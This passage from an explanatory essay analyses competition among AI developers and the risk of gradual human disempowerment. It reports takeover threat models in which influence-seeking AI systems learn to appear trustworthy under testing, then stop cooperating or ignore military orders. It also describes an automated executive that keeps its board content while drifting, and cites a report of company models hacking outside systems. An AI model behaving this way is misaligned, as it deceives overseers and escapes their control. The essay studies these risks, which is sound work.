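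The argument also depends on a first-mover advantage, which Askell and colleagues admitted might not exist. The first company to develop a technology can patent it, make it hard for users to switch, and secure scarce data, hardware and staff. Later entrants can copy the pioneer's research, see what customers want and wait until the regulations are clearer. Some economists think the advantages of entering later are often larger. Askell and colleagues were therefore analyzing pessimistic scenarios, in which being first brings at least a moderate advantage, rather than making a forecast.

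### A game between two companies

To find out when a company would take precautions, Askell and colleagues used a game with two companies, each of which can be careful or careless. A company gets a if both are careful, b if only it is careful, c if only it is careless, and d if both are careless. It believes that its rival will be careful with probability p, which measures its trust. Being careful pays when

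p·a + (1 − p)·b > p·c + (1 − p)·d.

Suppose a = 4, b = 0, c = 5 and d = 2. The left side is 4p and the right side is 3p + 2, so being careful would be the better choice only if p were above 2, which is impossible for a probability. Both companies are therefore careless however much they trust each other, and each gets 2 instead of the 4 it would get if both were careful.

If a fine lowers c to 3, the right side becomes p + 2, and being careful is the better choice once p is above 2/3. If a careful company also loses less to a careless one, so that b rises to 1, the required trust falls to 1/2. A fine can therefore work even if it is too small to deter every company by itself, as long as it makes being careful the better choice for companies that trust each other to be careful.

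Askell and colleagues identified five factors that make cooperation more likely, one for each term in the inequality. They illustrated these factors with examples, mostly from other industries, in *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), an OpenAI summary for a wider audience.

| Factor | Change in the game | Example |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | p rises | Companies reveal how much they spend on safety |
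| Shared upside | a rises | Companies that fight fraud meet to exchange methods, and all of them benefit |
| Low exposure | b rises | The EU requires lead-free solder in electronics, so a firm that complies loses little to one that does not |
| Low advantage | c falls | A USB plug that departs from the standard fits few devices |
| Shared downside | d falls | An accident at one nuclear plant damages trust in all of them |

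Starting from the case with c = 3, a change of one point in any of the four payoffs, in the direction given, lowers the required trust from 2/3 to 1/2. (A footnote in the paper swaps b and c, but the inequality gives the directions shown here.)

More trust does not always help. If the other payoffs keep their original values, but a disaster is so likely when both companies are careless that d is −2, being careful is the better choice only if p is below 2/3. A company that expects its rival to be careless will be careful, to avoid the worst outcome, while one that trusts its rival to be careful can safely take advantage of it by being careless. Askell and colleagues mention such games in their notes and set them aside, but a very dangerous technology could produce one.

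Repetition usually makes cooperation easier. Suppose the companies play repeatedly with the original payoffs, and each is careful until the other is careless, then careless in every later round. A company that breaks this pattern by being careless first gains 1 in that round and loses 2 in every later one, so being careful is the better choice if the chance of another round is more than 1/3. But if AI progress is very fast, the race may be closer to a single round. The threat of retaliation would then be weakest in the case that Askell and colleagues considered hardest for courts and regulators.

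Askell, Brundage and Hadfield also acknowledged that companies can be more or less careful, that a company may be careless without meaning to be, and that its rivals may be unable to tell whether it is keeping an agreement.

### Four strategies

The paper recommends four ways to improve the odds of cooperation. One is to correct false beliefs. A company may underrate the risks, or two companies may not know that they share a worry. Public statements can help, and Askell and colleagues cite the Asilomar AI Principles of 2017, whose signatories committed to avoiding an arms race. The paper also advises against needlessly hostile talk about AI development, for much the same reason as Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh.

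Companies can also do joint research, for example on verifying what a system can do, datasets for safety work, or countermeasures against faked audio and video. Better methods make precautions cheaper, and people who work together also learn what their rivals are doing.

Companies could also open more of their work to scrutiny by explaining their release decisions, letting visitors into their laboratories, or paying outsiders to find faults. Askell and colleagues did not want companies to disclose everything, because some systems are easy to misuse. They suggested that rivals open up in small steps, so that neither risks much before seeing whether the other reciprocates.

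The last strategy Askell, Brundage and Hadfield proposed is to reward high standards and penalise low ones. Besides praise, money and legal penalties, they suggested an incentive specific to AI, which is to give companies that behave well early access to the newest computing hardware.

Experience in other industries suggests that the last strategy matters most. American chemical companies regulate themselves through a programme called Responsible Care, and nuclear operators do so through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which they founded after the Three Mile Island accident. Observers generally consider the nuclear scheme more successful. Askell and colleagues suggest this may be because a government agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, can monitor it and impose real sanctions. Two cases are too few to settle the question, but the difference is consistent with the game, in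 which trust has no effect unless c is low enough.

AI companies have since taken up some of these ideas. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, describes the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit through which Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI fund safety research and share some information. Few details of the information-sharing are public. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic also tested each other's models in a pilot. Both examples involve joint research and openness, which require a smaller sacrifice from a company than slowing down would.

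### OpenAI's promise to assist a rival

OpenAI had already said in its 2018 Charter that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting" it. The company said it feared a late race without enough time for safety precautions.

In the game, this promise raises b for a careful leader, because one fewer competitor could overtake it while it stopped to run tests. The promise might also reduce what the 2013 race model calls enmity, since a company that expects to join the winner has less to fear from losing. But OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival was close enough and careful enough. If every company believes it is the most careful, none will find a rival worth assisting. The promise also doesn't stop the other companies in the race from overtaking the leader.

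Felstead quoted the promise from the Charter in November 2025, so OpenAI had not formally dropped it by then. The company was still competing hard in September 2026. Basu (2026) writes in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that OpenAI presented a range of more autonomous products on a single day and was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. This does not break the promise, because its condition may not have arisen, but it shows how little the promise restrains OpenAI until that condition is met.

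On the same day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". This suggests that he expected the stock market to make such decisions harder, whereas well-informed markets are supposed to make them easier.

### The call to pace the frontier

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*. According to Fudenberg and Koh, they wanted the U.S. government to support international work on the tools needed for a managed slowdown. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Elon Musk and other industry leaders soon supported the idea.

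These statements apply the first of the four strategies, since each company now knows that its rivals say they share the concern. But a statement is easy to make and does not reduce what a company would gain by pressing ahead. Critics raised a different objection, that government intervention might mainly protect established firms and their profits.

Fudenberg and Koh, economists at MIT and Columbia, asked whether profit-seeking firms could slow down without government intervention. In their model, two firms continuously choose how fast to improve their AI, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). Safety research advances at a constant speed g between 0 and 1. While the more capable firm's AI is ahead of safety research, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits. Pacing means advancing only as fast as safety research, and racing means going at full speed.

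A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at a lower rate, β, with its rival's. Racing adds 1 − g more capability per unit of time than pacing does. If both firms race, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β) than if both pace. A firm that paces while its rival races gives up (1 − g)α. Firms race when the risk of disaster is below the smaller of these two quantities. When it is between them, racing and pacing are both equilibria. When it is above the larger, pacing is an equilibrium, but racing regardless of what the rival does is not.

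For example, suppose α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, which gives thresholds of 0.5 and 1. At a risk of 0.9 per unit of time and a discount rate of 3, two equal firms that pace forever earn a total worth 0.40 times their initial rate of profit, while two that race earn 0.345 times theirs. If a firm with a small lead slows down and its rival does not, the leader earns only 0.340 times its initial rate. Each firm would like to pace, but only if the other does, as in the earlier game with c = 3. They can hold each other to the agreed pace by threatening to race forever if either departs from it.

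Below the lower threshold, the firms earn more by racing together than by pacing together. They then have no collective action problem, and building trust between them would not slow them down. A risk too low to restrain them could still be far too high for the public, because the firms in the model count only their own lost profits.

Pacing also has to start before capabilities get too far ahead of safety research. After that point, two equal firms race even under the pacing strategy, because waiting for safety research to catch up would cost them too much profit and would not remove the danger in the meantime.

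### Why hidden capabilities make restraint harder

AI companies often use models internally before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh represent this as a delay, L, between developing a capability and releasing it. The rival first sees the capability at release. A firm can race in secret during the delay and build a lead of (1 − g)L, which is permanent by the time its rival responds. The longer the delay, the more a firm gains by breaking an agreement to pace.

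The effect depends on the level of risk. The last column of this table follows from their formula for the example above, assuming the risk is constant whenever capabilities are ahead of safety.

| Risk of disaster per unit of time | Equilibria when capabilities are visible | Longest delay at which pacing can last |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Racing | None |
| 0.6 | Racing or pacing | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | Racing or pacing | 0.61 |
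| Above 1 | Pacing | Any |

The units of time are arbitrary, but the comparison shows that firms that consider the danger moderate can tolerate much less secrecy than firms that consider it severe. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies commit to revealing internal progress, perhaps through an outside evaluator, such as METR, working inside the company.

In the 2013 race model, information about capabilities could increase the danger, but the teams in that model cannot respond to what they learn. Firms in the 2026 model can respond, so they need to see what their rivals are doing. The 2026 assumption is closer to how AI companies behave, so the case for openness is stronger than the 2013 results suggest, at least between companies that have agreed to slow down.

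### One company's restraint and a common rule

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (November 2026) gives illustrative numbers for the same problem. In its model, three laboratories divide their computing power among customers, safety research and capabilities research. The model covers the period between an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. If the laboratories race, they put half of their computing power into capabilities and finish in 18 months, with a 75 per cent probability of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximises their joint payoff, they take 69 months, and the probability is 6 per cent.

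The gap comes from what each side demands in return for a month's delay. With N laboratories, a monthly discount rate r, a contest sensitivity κ (how much the chance of winning depends on arriving early) and a prize that makes up a share π of the industry's value, a racing laboratory accepts the delay only if it reduces the cumulative hazard by at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

With N = 3, r = 0.25 per cent, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, this comes to about 8.3 per cent. Of this, 0.25 percentage points come from the ordinary loss from waiting, 0.5 from each laboratory counting only a third of the hazard its own speed adds, and 7.5 from the fear of losing the prize to a rival. Under a common rule nobody gains or loses a place, so the laboratories would accept a month's delay for a reduction of only 0.25 per cent.

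The size of the prize effect is mostly an assumption. The model assumes that racing laboratories put half of their computing power into capabilities, and sets κ to produce that result. The 75 per cent probability at full speed is also a judgement, from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. If it is 25 per cent instead, a common rule lowers it to about 4 per cent, and the prize explains less of the difference.

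If one laboratory cut its capability research almost to nothing, its two rivals would cut theirs from 50 to 35 per cent of their computing power, and the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 57 per cent. A more modest limit on all three laboratories, a common rule that delayed each by at most 12 months, would lower the probability more, to 47 per cent.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* also concludes that a voluntary pledge on speed would not last, because each laboratory would gain by speeding up again. Fudenberg and Koh find that such restraint can last when the risk is high enough. The results differ mainly because the three laboratories in the first paper's model each choose one level of research for the whole period, so none can punish a rival for breaking the pledge. The pessimistic result applies best to companies that cannot observe one another or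 cannot react in time.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The one-page agreement commits each company to four layers of control:

- internal monitoring of what its models can do and whether they are aligned
- an internal team that checks that the monitoring works
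- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the results

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. Basu reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding". It contains no penalties, although it leaves room for future laws. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Amodei, who had just called for a slower pace, signed the accord but called it only "a start".

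The accord covers part of what Askell and colleagues recommended in 2019. Outside auditors and common standards could give the companies more reason to trust one another. But the companies do not have to publish the audit results, so rivals may learn little from them. Without penalties, a careless company gains as much as before. In this respect the accord resembles the chemical industry's programme more than the nuclear industry's.

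It also contains no limit on speed. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* estimates what better safety work could achieve without one. If every laboratory raised the share of its computing power devoted to safety from 5 to 25 per cent, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 per cent. The laboratories would cancel part of the benefit by racing faster, putting 75 per cent of their computing power into capabilities. With the same share devoted to safety and a common rule on speed, the probability would be about 4 per cent. On these figures, audits that led to much more safety work would be well worth having, but most of the danger would remain.

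All six signatories are American companies. Three days later, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that the president did not want to extend cooperation to China. An American company that slowed down would therefore have no assurance that its Chinese rivals would do the same, so its exposure would remain high.

On the day of the signing, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Basu described the accord as a response to the most alarming series of AI safety failures so far. The *Times* report fits the prediction that companies under pressure will invest too little in safety, but it does not show that competition was why the executives dismissed the warnings.

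### Antitrust law

An agreement between competitors to slow down may look like an agreement to restrict output, which antitrust law exists to prevent. Askell and colleagues were aware of this and wanted joint research only where it complied with the law. They referred readers to guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which the US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission issued in 2000. Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, notes that these guidelines stopped being the agencies' joint position in 2024.

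Felstead argues that fear of legal action may deter companies from cooperating on safety, even if that fear is unfounded. In 2024 Anthropic asked regulators to clarify which kinds of safety coordination the law allowed. Felstead lists several kinds that companies might want, including joint testing, reports of near misses, shared computing power and an agreed pause if a model crosses a danger threshold. He proposes legislation or official guidance to protect such cooperation.

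These forms of cooperation carry different legal risks. Two companies can test each other's models and still compete as hard as before, but in a pause they deliberately hold back a product. That makes a pause, the measure that would do most to slow a race, among the hardest to reconcile with competition law. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* supports distinguishing standards for safety and the pace of research from agreements on prices or output. It does not claim that an exemption would be harmless, and it cites a law firm's view that even the accord's regular meetings on standards may raise antitrust concerns.

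A government could avoid much of the difficulty by imposing the rule itself, since companies can obey a law without having to agree on anything with their rivals. It would then face the problems with regulation that Askell and colleagues described, especially the need for regulators who understand the technology.

### Harm from too little investment in safety

Askell and colleagues consider a wide range of harms. They list accidents, such as the failure of an AI system with a faulty goal in a critical role, and misuse, such as the use of facial recognition to suppress political speech. They also include structural harms: job losses, military conflict and threats to political institutions. In a footnote they mention Bostrom's idea of a decisive strategic advantage, but as something a company might gain over others. They do not describe AI systems taking power from people.

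In their account, racing leads to all these harms by making companies invest too little in responsible development, which includes security and social impact as well as safety. A company in a hurry may neglect all three, so a race could increase misuse and job losses as well as accidents, a broader claim than any in the 2013 model. The 2026 models are narrower. Fudenberg and Koh do not specify the disaster that ends the firms' profits, while *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* attributes it to misaligned AI. In both models, speed does no harm if safety work keeps up.

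Much of the harm on the 2019 list would occur even if every system worked as intended. Askell and colleagues propose that companies examine the effects of their systems more carefully and hold back those that would do too much damage. This remedy suits facial recognition, where a developer can add safeguards or refuse to build the product.

Cooperation on safety does less for the banks that cannot bring back their loan officers. Even if the companies that supply the lending systems tested them thoroughly and all agreed to the same strict standards, a bank that returned to human decisions would still lose customers. OpenAI explains in its summary of the paper that developers cooperate by taking proper precautions, not "by ceasing to compete". The banks hand decisions to machines because of the competition that remains.

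## Losing control to competition without an accident

*What failure looks like* (March 2019), by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, describes how people could slowly lose influence over the world while many of them were getting richer. Bostrom's chapter on multipolar outcomes and Dafoe's sentence on value erosion had already raised a similar possibility. In Christiano's version, this could happen through the widespread use of machine learning by ordinary companies and governments, without a sudden breakthrough.

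### Christiano's slow failure and sudden failure

The first part of the story is about goals that are easy to measure. A police force can count reported crimes more easily than it can tell how much crime it has prevented. Machine learning is very good at raising a score, because it can try a huge number of strategies and keep the ones that work, but it helps much less with goals that nobody can score. Christiano expected this gap to widen until police systems hid their failures and suppressed complaints, and companies profited mostly by manipulating customers and regulators. Investors would still own shares, but their advisers would only make them believe they had influence.

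For a while, people could notice such problems and choose better measures. As the systems grew more complex, people would find this work too hard as well, automate it, and judge the results by yet another measure. There might never be a moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong. A state that "put on the brakes" would soon fall behind others economically and militarily.

In the second part, some AI systems seek influence for its own sake. Training keeps the systems that perform well, and a system that seeks influence has reason to perform well because people will then rely on it. Testing whether systems seem trustworthy may only train them to appear trustworthy. Once society could no longer recover from many systems failing together, the influence-seeking systems would have little reason to keep cooperating. Christiano thought the breakdown would probably come during a war, a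 natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. It could also happen quietly, with military leaders giving an order and finding that it was not carried out.

The second part describes a takeover by many systems instead of one. The first is harder to classify. Christiano called both parts the most important problems "if we fail to solve intent alignment", and repeated this condition in a reply to a reader. The police chief in the example wants less crime, but the system pursues fewer reports of crime. If it tried to do what the chief wanted, this problem would mostly disappear.

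Some of the harm would remain even if systems were perfectly obedient, because a company whose owners care only about profit could use such a system to manipulate its customers. But most of the gradual loss of control in the first part depends on systems with slightly wrong aims, and competition matters mainly because it makes those systems hard to give up.

### Companies that automate step by step

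In 2020 Andrew Critch and David Krueger published a research agenda, *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*. They examined cases where many people delegate to many AI systems, as well as the case of one person instructing one system. One danger they considered was automation that first puts people out of work and eventually leads to human extinction.

Critch (2021) illustrates this danger with a story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*. In the story, technology companies start selling software that helps managers make more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can do nearly all of their work, including settling disputes between employees. Companies that do not use it fall behind, so automation spreads through almost every industry, and some companies automate even the chief executive's job.

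The most automated companies make deals fastest, and they increasingly trade with one another. Some of them make robots and factories, and one develops software that can do engineering, including improving the management software. Within a few years, machines have replaced nearly all the workers, who retire on generous terms. The companies now form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside.

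People receive so many cheap goods that it is hard to persuade a court that anyone has been harmed. Board members cannot tell whether their companies are serving people or only keeping them satisfied. In one version, governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract more of the companies and grow faster, so the stricter countries relax their rules too. By the time everyone recognises the danger, people depend on the companies for basic needs and cannot stop them. The companies eventually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, and humanity dies out.

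Critch told several versions of the story, changing who did what. In one, engineers automate their jobs before managers do, and in another, the banks automate themselves instead of being bypassed. Every version ends the same way, because competitive pressure to produce replaces whichever step is slowest. Critch compared this to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and it matters little who walks in front. Citing the 2013 race model, he counted the race to the bottom on safety as another process of this kind, where changing a single company achieves little.

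Christiano doubted that the story could happen with aligned systems. An aligned system could run a company as efficiently as any other and still give the proceeds to the shareholders, so he didn't see why they would end up with nothing. Critch answered with the example of an automated chief executive that at first meets the board regularly to check that it is doing what the board wants. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells it to go ahead without them. Every board wishes the others would resume their meetings, but a board that did so alone would fall behind its competitors.

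Christiano replied that a system that keeps its board content while drifting away from what the board really wants is a standard example of misalignment. Critch saw alignment as a matter of degree and thought a tiny shortfall could matter a great deal. Multiplying 1 by itself a million times gives 1, but doing the same with 0.9999 gives almost 0. Small errors could similarly add up to ruin if each one is permanent. This comparison applies less well to a company whose board can still find and correct errors, so the disagreement is partly about how long boards could keep doing so under competition.

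Christiano and Critch also disagreed about how much of a competitive disadvantage it is to spend money on people. Christiano considered an owner who saves 95 per cent of their income while the average is 99 per cent. He estimated that the owner's share of the world's wealth would fall by only about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. Critch agreed that supporting people would cost little in the long run, but thought that companies and countries that ignored human values could gain an early lead, and that others would then copy them.

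Carl Shulman, who co-wrote the 2013 race model, sided with Christiano. He argued that honest AI advisers would warn the leaders of the great powers that they were about to die along with everyone else, and that these few governments were strong enough to force a slowdown. He thought competition was dangerous mainly because it would lead people to give badly aligned systems too much freedom. Critch estimated a chance of 10 per cent or more that rival societies would give up control step by step until humanity died out, and a chance of at most about 3 per cent that a single power would take over the world.

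### Why institutions might stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025), which Krueger co-authored, gives the fullest account of this kind of danger. It defines the outcome as one in which people are unable to "meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes".

People influence institutions partly by voting and by choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, the machine-learning conference version of their paper, that institutions also serve people because they need people to function. AI could weaken both kinds of influence by replacing human work and thought.

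Companies need workers, and wages give workers money to spend. A company that keeps its staff when machines are cheaper loses business to one that switches. As people lose their wages, companies have less reason to produce what people want. People also lose the management jobs in which they decided what companies did.

Culture changes in a similar way. AI systems can produce articles, films and conversation more cheaply than people can, and whatever holds people's attention will spread, even if it exploits psychological weaknesses. In the past, an ideology that left its followers unable to work or raise children also weakened the groups that adopted it, but this no longer holds such ideologies back once machines do the work.

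Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army, which gives them a reason to keep people reasonably content. A state that gets its revenue from AI companies and its security from machines has less reason to do so. Politicians may still formally make decisions but rely on AI systems to draft laws and interpret existing ones. If rival states act faster, officials may come to see human judgement as an inefficiency or a security risk.

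Losing control in one area can lead to losing it in the others. A company that grows rich by automating can lobby for laws that suit it, while AI-made culture makes the change seem natural. A co-author later said the most worrying possibility was the spread of the idea that people should hand over as much power to AI as quickly as possible.

The process could begin before machines work on their own. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, suggests that people working alone will first have to compete with teams of people and AI assistants. If these teams are more efficient but their work reflects the assistants' suggestions more than anyone's values, important work could move away from human values while people are still doing it.

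Armed forces would face similar pressure. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes commanders who compare human operators with faster and cheaper machines and conclude that keeping the humans would be irresponsible. It suggests an unusual form of arms control in which each country insists that its adversaries keep people in charge of their weapons. Both sides would have reason to agree, since a rival that relies on human decisions is slower and less likely to start a war by machine error, but neither could easily check that the other was complying.

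### What safety work changes

A race to the bottom on safety is among developers, but in the accounts of Critch and of Kulveit and colleagues, most of the pressure is on the companies and governments that use AI. They hand over decisions to AI because those that refuse lose customers, territory or influence to those that don't.

| | Race to the bottom on safety | Handover through competition |
|---|---|---|
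| Who competes | Developers | Companies, governments and armed forces that use AI |
| What they give up | Tests and other precautions | Human decisions |
| How harm comes about | A system fails | Institutions no longer need people or answer to them |
| What more reliable systems do | Reduce the harm | Prevent failures, but also make human checks seem pointless |

Safer systems could even speed up the handover. Suppose a bank's loan officers cost 5 per cent of its revenue and catch every mistake its lending system makes. If unchecked mistakes would cost the bank 8 per cent, it keeps the officers. If safety research then cuts that cost to 2 per cent, the bank gains 3 per cent by dismissing them and can offer cheaper loans. Its rivals have to do the same or lose customers. Perfect safety removes the danger in the 2013 race model, but in this example it would remove the bank's last commercial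 reason to employ the officers.

Safety still matters, because unsafe systems would cause bad loans and might lead to a takeover. But a testing standard would not be enough to keep people in charge of lending. A rule requiring all banks to employ loan officers might work, if it also covered foreign banks and the officers did more than automatically approve the system's recommendations.

### Would people resist?

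In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that such accounts treat people as onlookers. Kulveit and colleagues describe changes that reinforce one another, but Jedlička thinks they leave out the reactions that could slow or reverse them. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, American screenwriters went on strike for rules on the use of AI. Many workers threatened by AI are highly skilled, which may help them organise. Countries also differ, so Jedlička expects several paths instead of one worldwide decline. The European Union, for example, may cushion job losses better than the United States.

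People seem very likely to resist, but the historical cases do not show that they would succeed. Jedlička acknowledges that the machine-breakers' direct effect was often short-lived. Strikes work because employers need the strikers, and Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose this source of influence. Resistance would therefore have the best chance early, while companies and armies still depend on people. Differences between countries help only if the more cautious ones can stay cautious without falling behind.

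### Could those in charge coordinate?

Tom Davidson made the strongest case against the paper in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), arguing that the convincing versions of its argument either depend on misaligned AI or end with a few people holding most of the power. People would lose their wages, but some would still own companies and land, and aligned systems could invest on their behalf. If AI systems earned wages of their own, governments could tax them. Owners and leaders would therefore keep their power even if most people lost theirs.

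These people would lose power too only if they competed so hard that they all lost control, even though truthful AI advisers were telling them what was happening. Davidson found this hard to believe. Only a few countries and companies lead in AI, so few people would have to agree, and they would deal with one another repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier. A gradual process would also give them time to respond. Davidson guessed that everyone losing power despite aligned AI was about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment.

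Davidson also tried to make the best case for the other side. Companies might know how to build truthful AI but sell flattering AI because customers and politicians prefer it, which would leave no trusted adviser to give a warning. Rival states might also be unable to verify each other's promises, because each would refuse to let the other's AI inspect its own AI's training data and code for fear of losing secrets. Davidson found this case more convincing than expected but still doubted it, because AI companies' own staff would want truthful systems, and systems that have to be truthful where people can check them may be truthful elsewhere too.

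In reply, Kulveit questioned whether the people formally in charge would keep actual control. Britain collects taxes in the name of the king, who has almost no say in how the government spends them. An AI system that works for a government may be aligned to the institution rather than to anyone in it, and officials would then only approve its decisions. If it were aligned to the president personally, the result would be a dictatorship. Kulveit also thought that wealth would offer less protection than Davidson supposed, because property rights depend on the state and whoever produces culture influences what the rich want.

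A co-author added that leaders might knowingly accept bad bargains. For example, a ruler might choose to be rich and powerful for a hundred years and let an AI system take over afterwards. If enough people made such deals, others would have to make them too to keep up. Even leaders who wanted to cooperate could fail to agree on how to divide the gains.

Replying to other critics, Krueger and Kulveit doubted that good advice would be enough. An honest AI system might tell its owner that it could build a more competitive successor that had only a 90 per cent chance of being aligned, and an owner under pressure might accept. This would bring back the risk of an accident, even though the first system had done exactly what its owner asked. Or an AI adviser might explain that only a massive reform of the government could help, but refuse to assist with anything that would destabilise the government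 because that was illegal.

Both sides appeal to history. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, David Duvenaud, another co-author, pointed out that English aristocrats had land and political connections before the Industrial Revolution, yet mostly missed out on the new wealth. A reader of Davidson's post objected that English kings did not lose power quietly and gradually. Parliament's side executed Charles I and overthrew James II, and later kings gave way partly because they had seen what happened to others. On this reading, the nearest equivalent would be a violent AI takeover in some countries, followed by peaceful surrender in the rest.

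The aristocrats' decline shows that owning the old sources of wealth is not enough to keep power. But they lost power to manufacturers and merchants who wanted it for themselves, and an obedient AI system would not want it. Davidson's objection is therefore strong for the few people who control such systems but weak for everyone else, who would lose their influence even if every system worked as intended. Whether they lose it to an institution run by machines or to a small elite depends mostly on whether leaders can still overrule their own institutions, the point on which Davidson and Kulveit disagree.

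### Is handing over decisions a loss?

Some critics accept that people may hand over most decisions, but question whether this would be bad. The AI researcher Matthew Barnett, commenting on Kulveit's announcement of the paper, argued that a gradual and peaceful loss of human power could be good from an impartial point of view. He compared it to the decline of the aristocracy, which few people regret. That decline benefited the descendants of servants and farm workers, so the comparison is weaker if the machines that replace people have no experiences and therefore cannot benefit.

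Davidson made the more modest point that people are often selfish and incompetent, and that refusing to hand control to a well-aligned AI system could be a serious mistake. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that people can keep control of the things they care about without directly controlling the AI systems. A patient who leaves an operation to a surgeon has not lost control in this sense, because the surgeon works towards the patient's recovery and the patient can go elsewhere next time. The banks' customers might also be happy with automated lending for years, but they would find out how much control they had only when they wanted something different, and by then no bank could afford to offer it.
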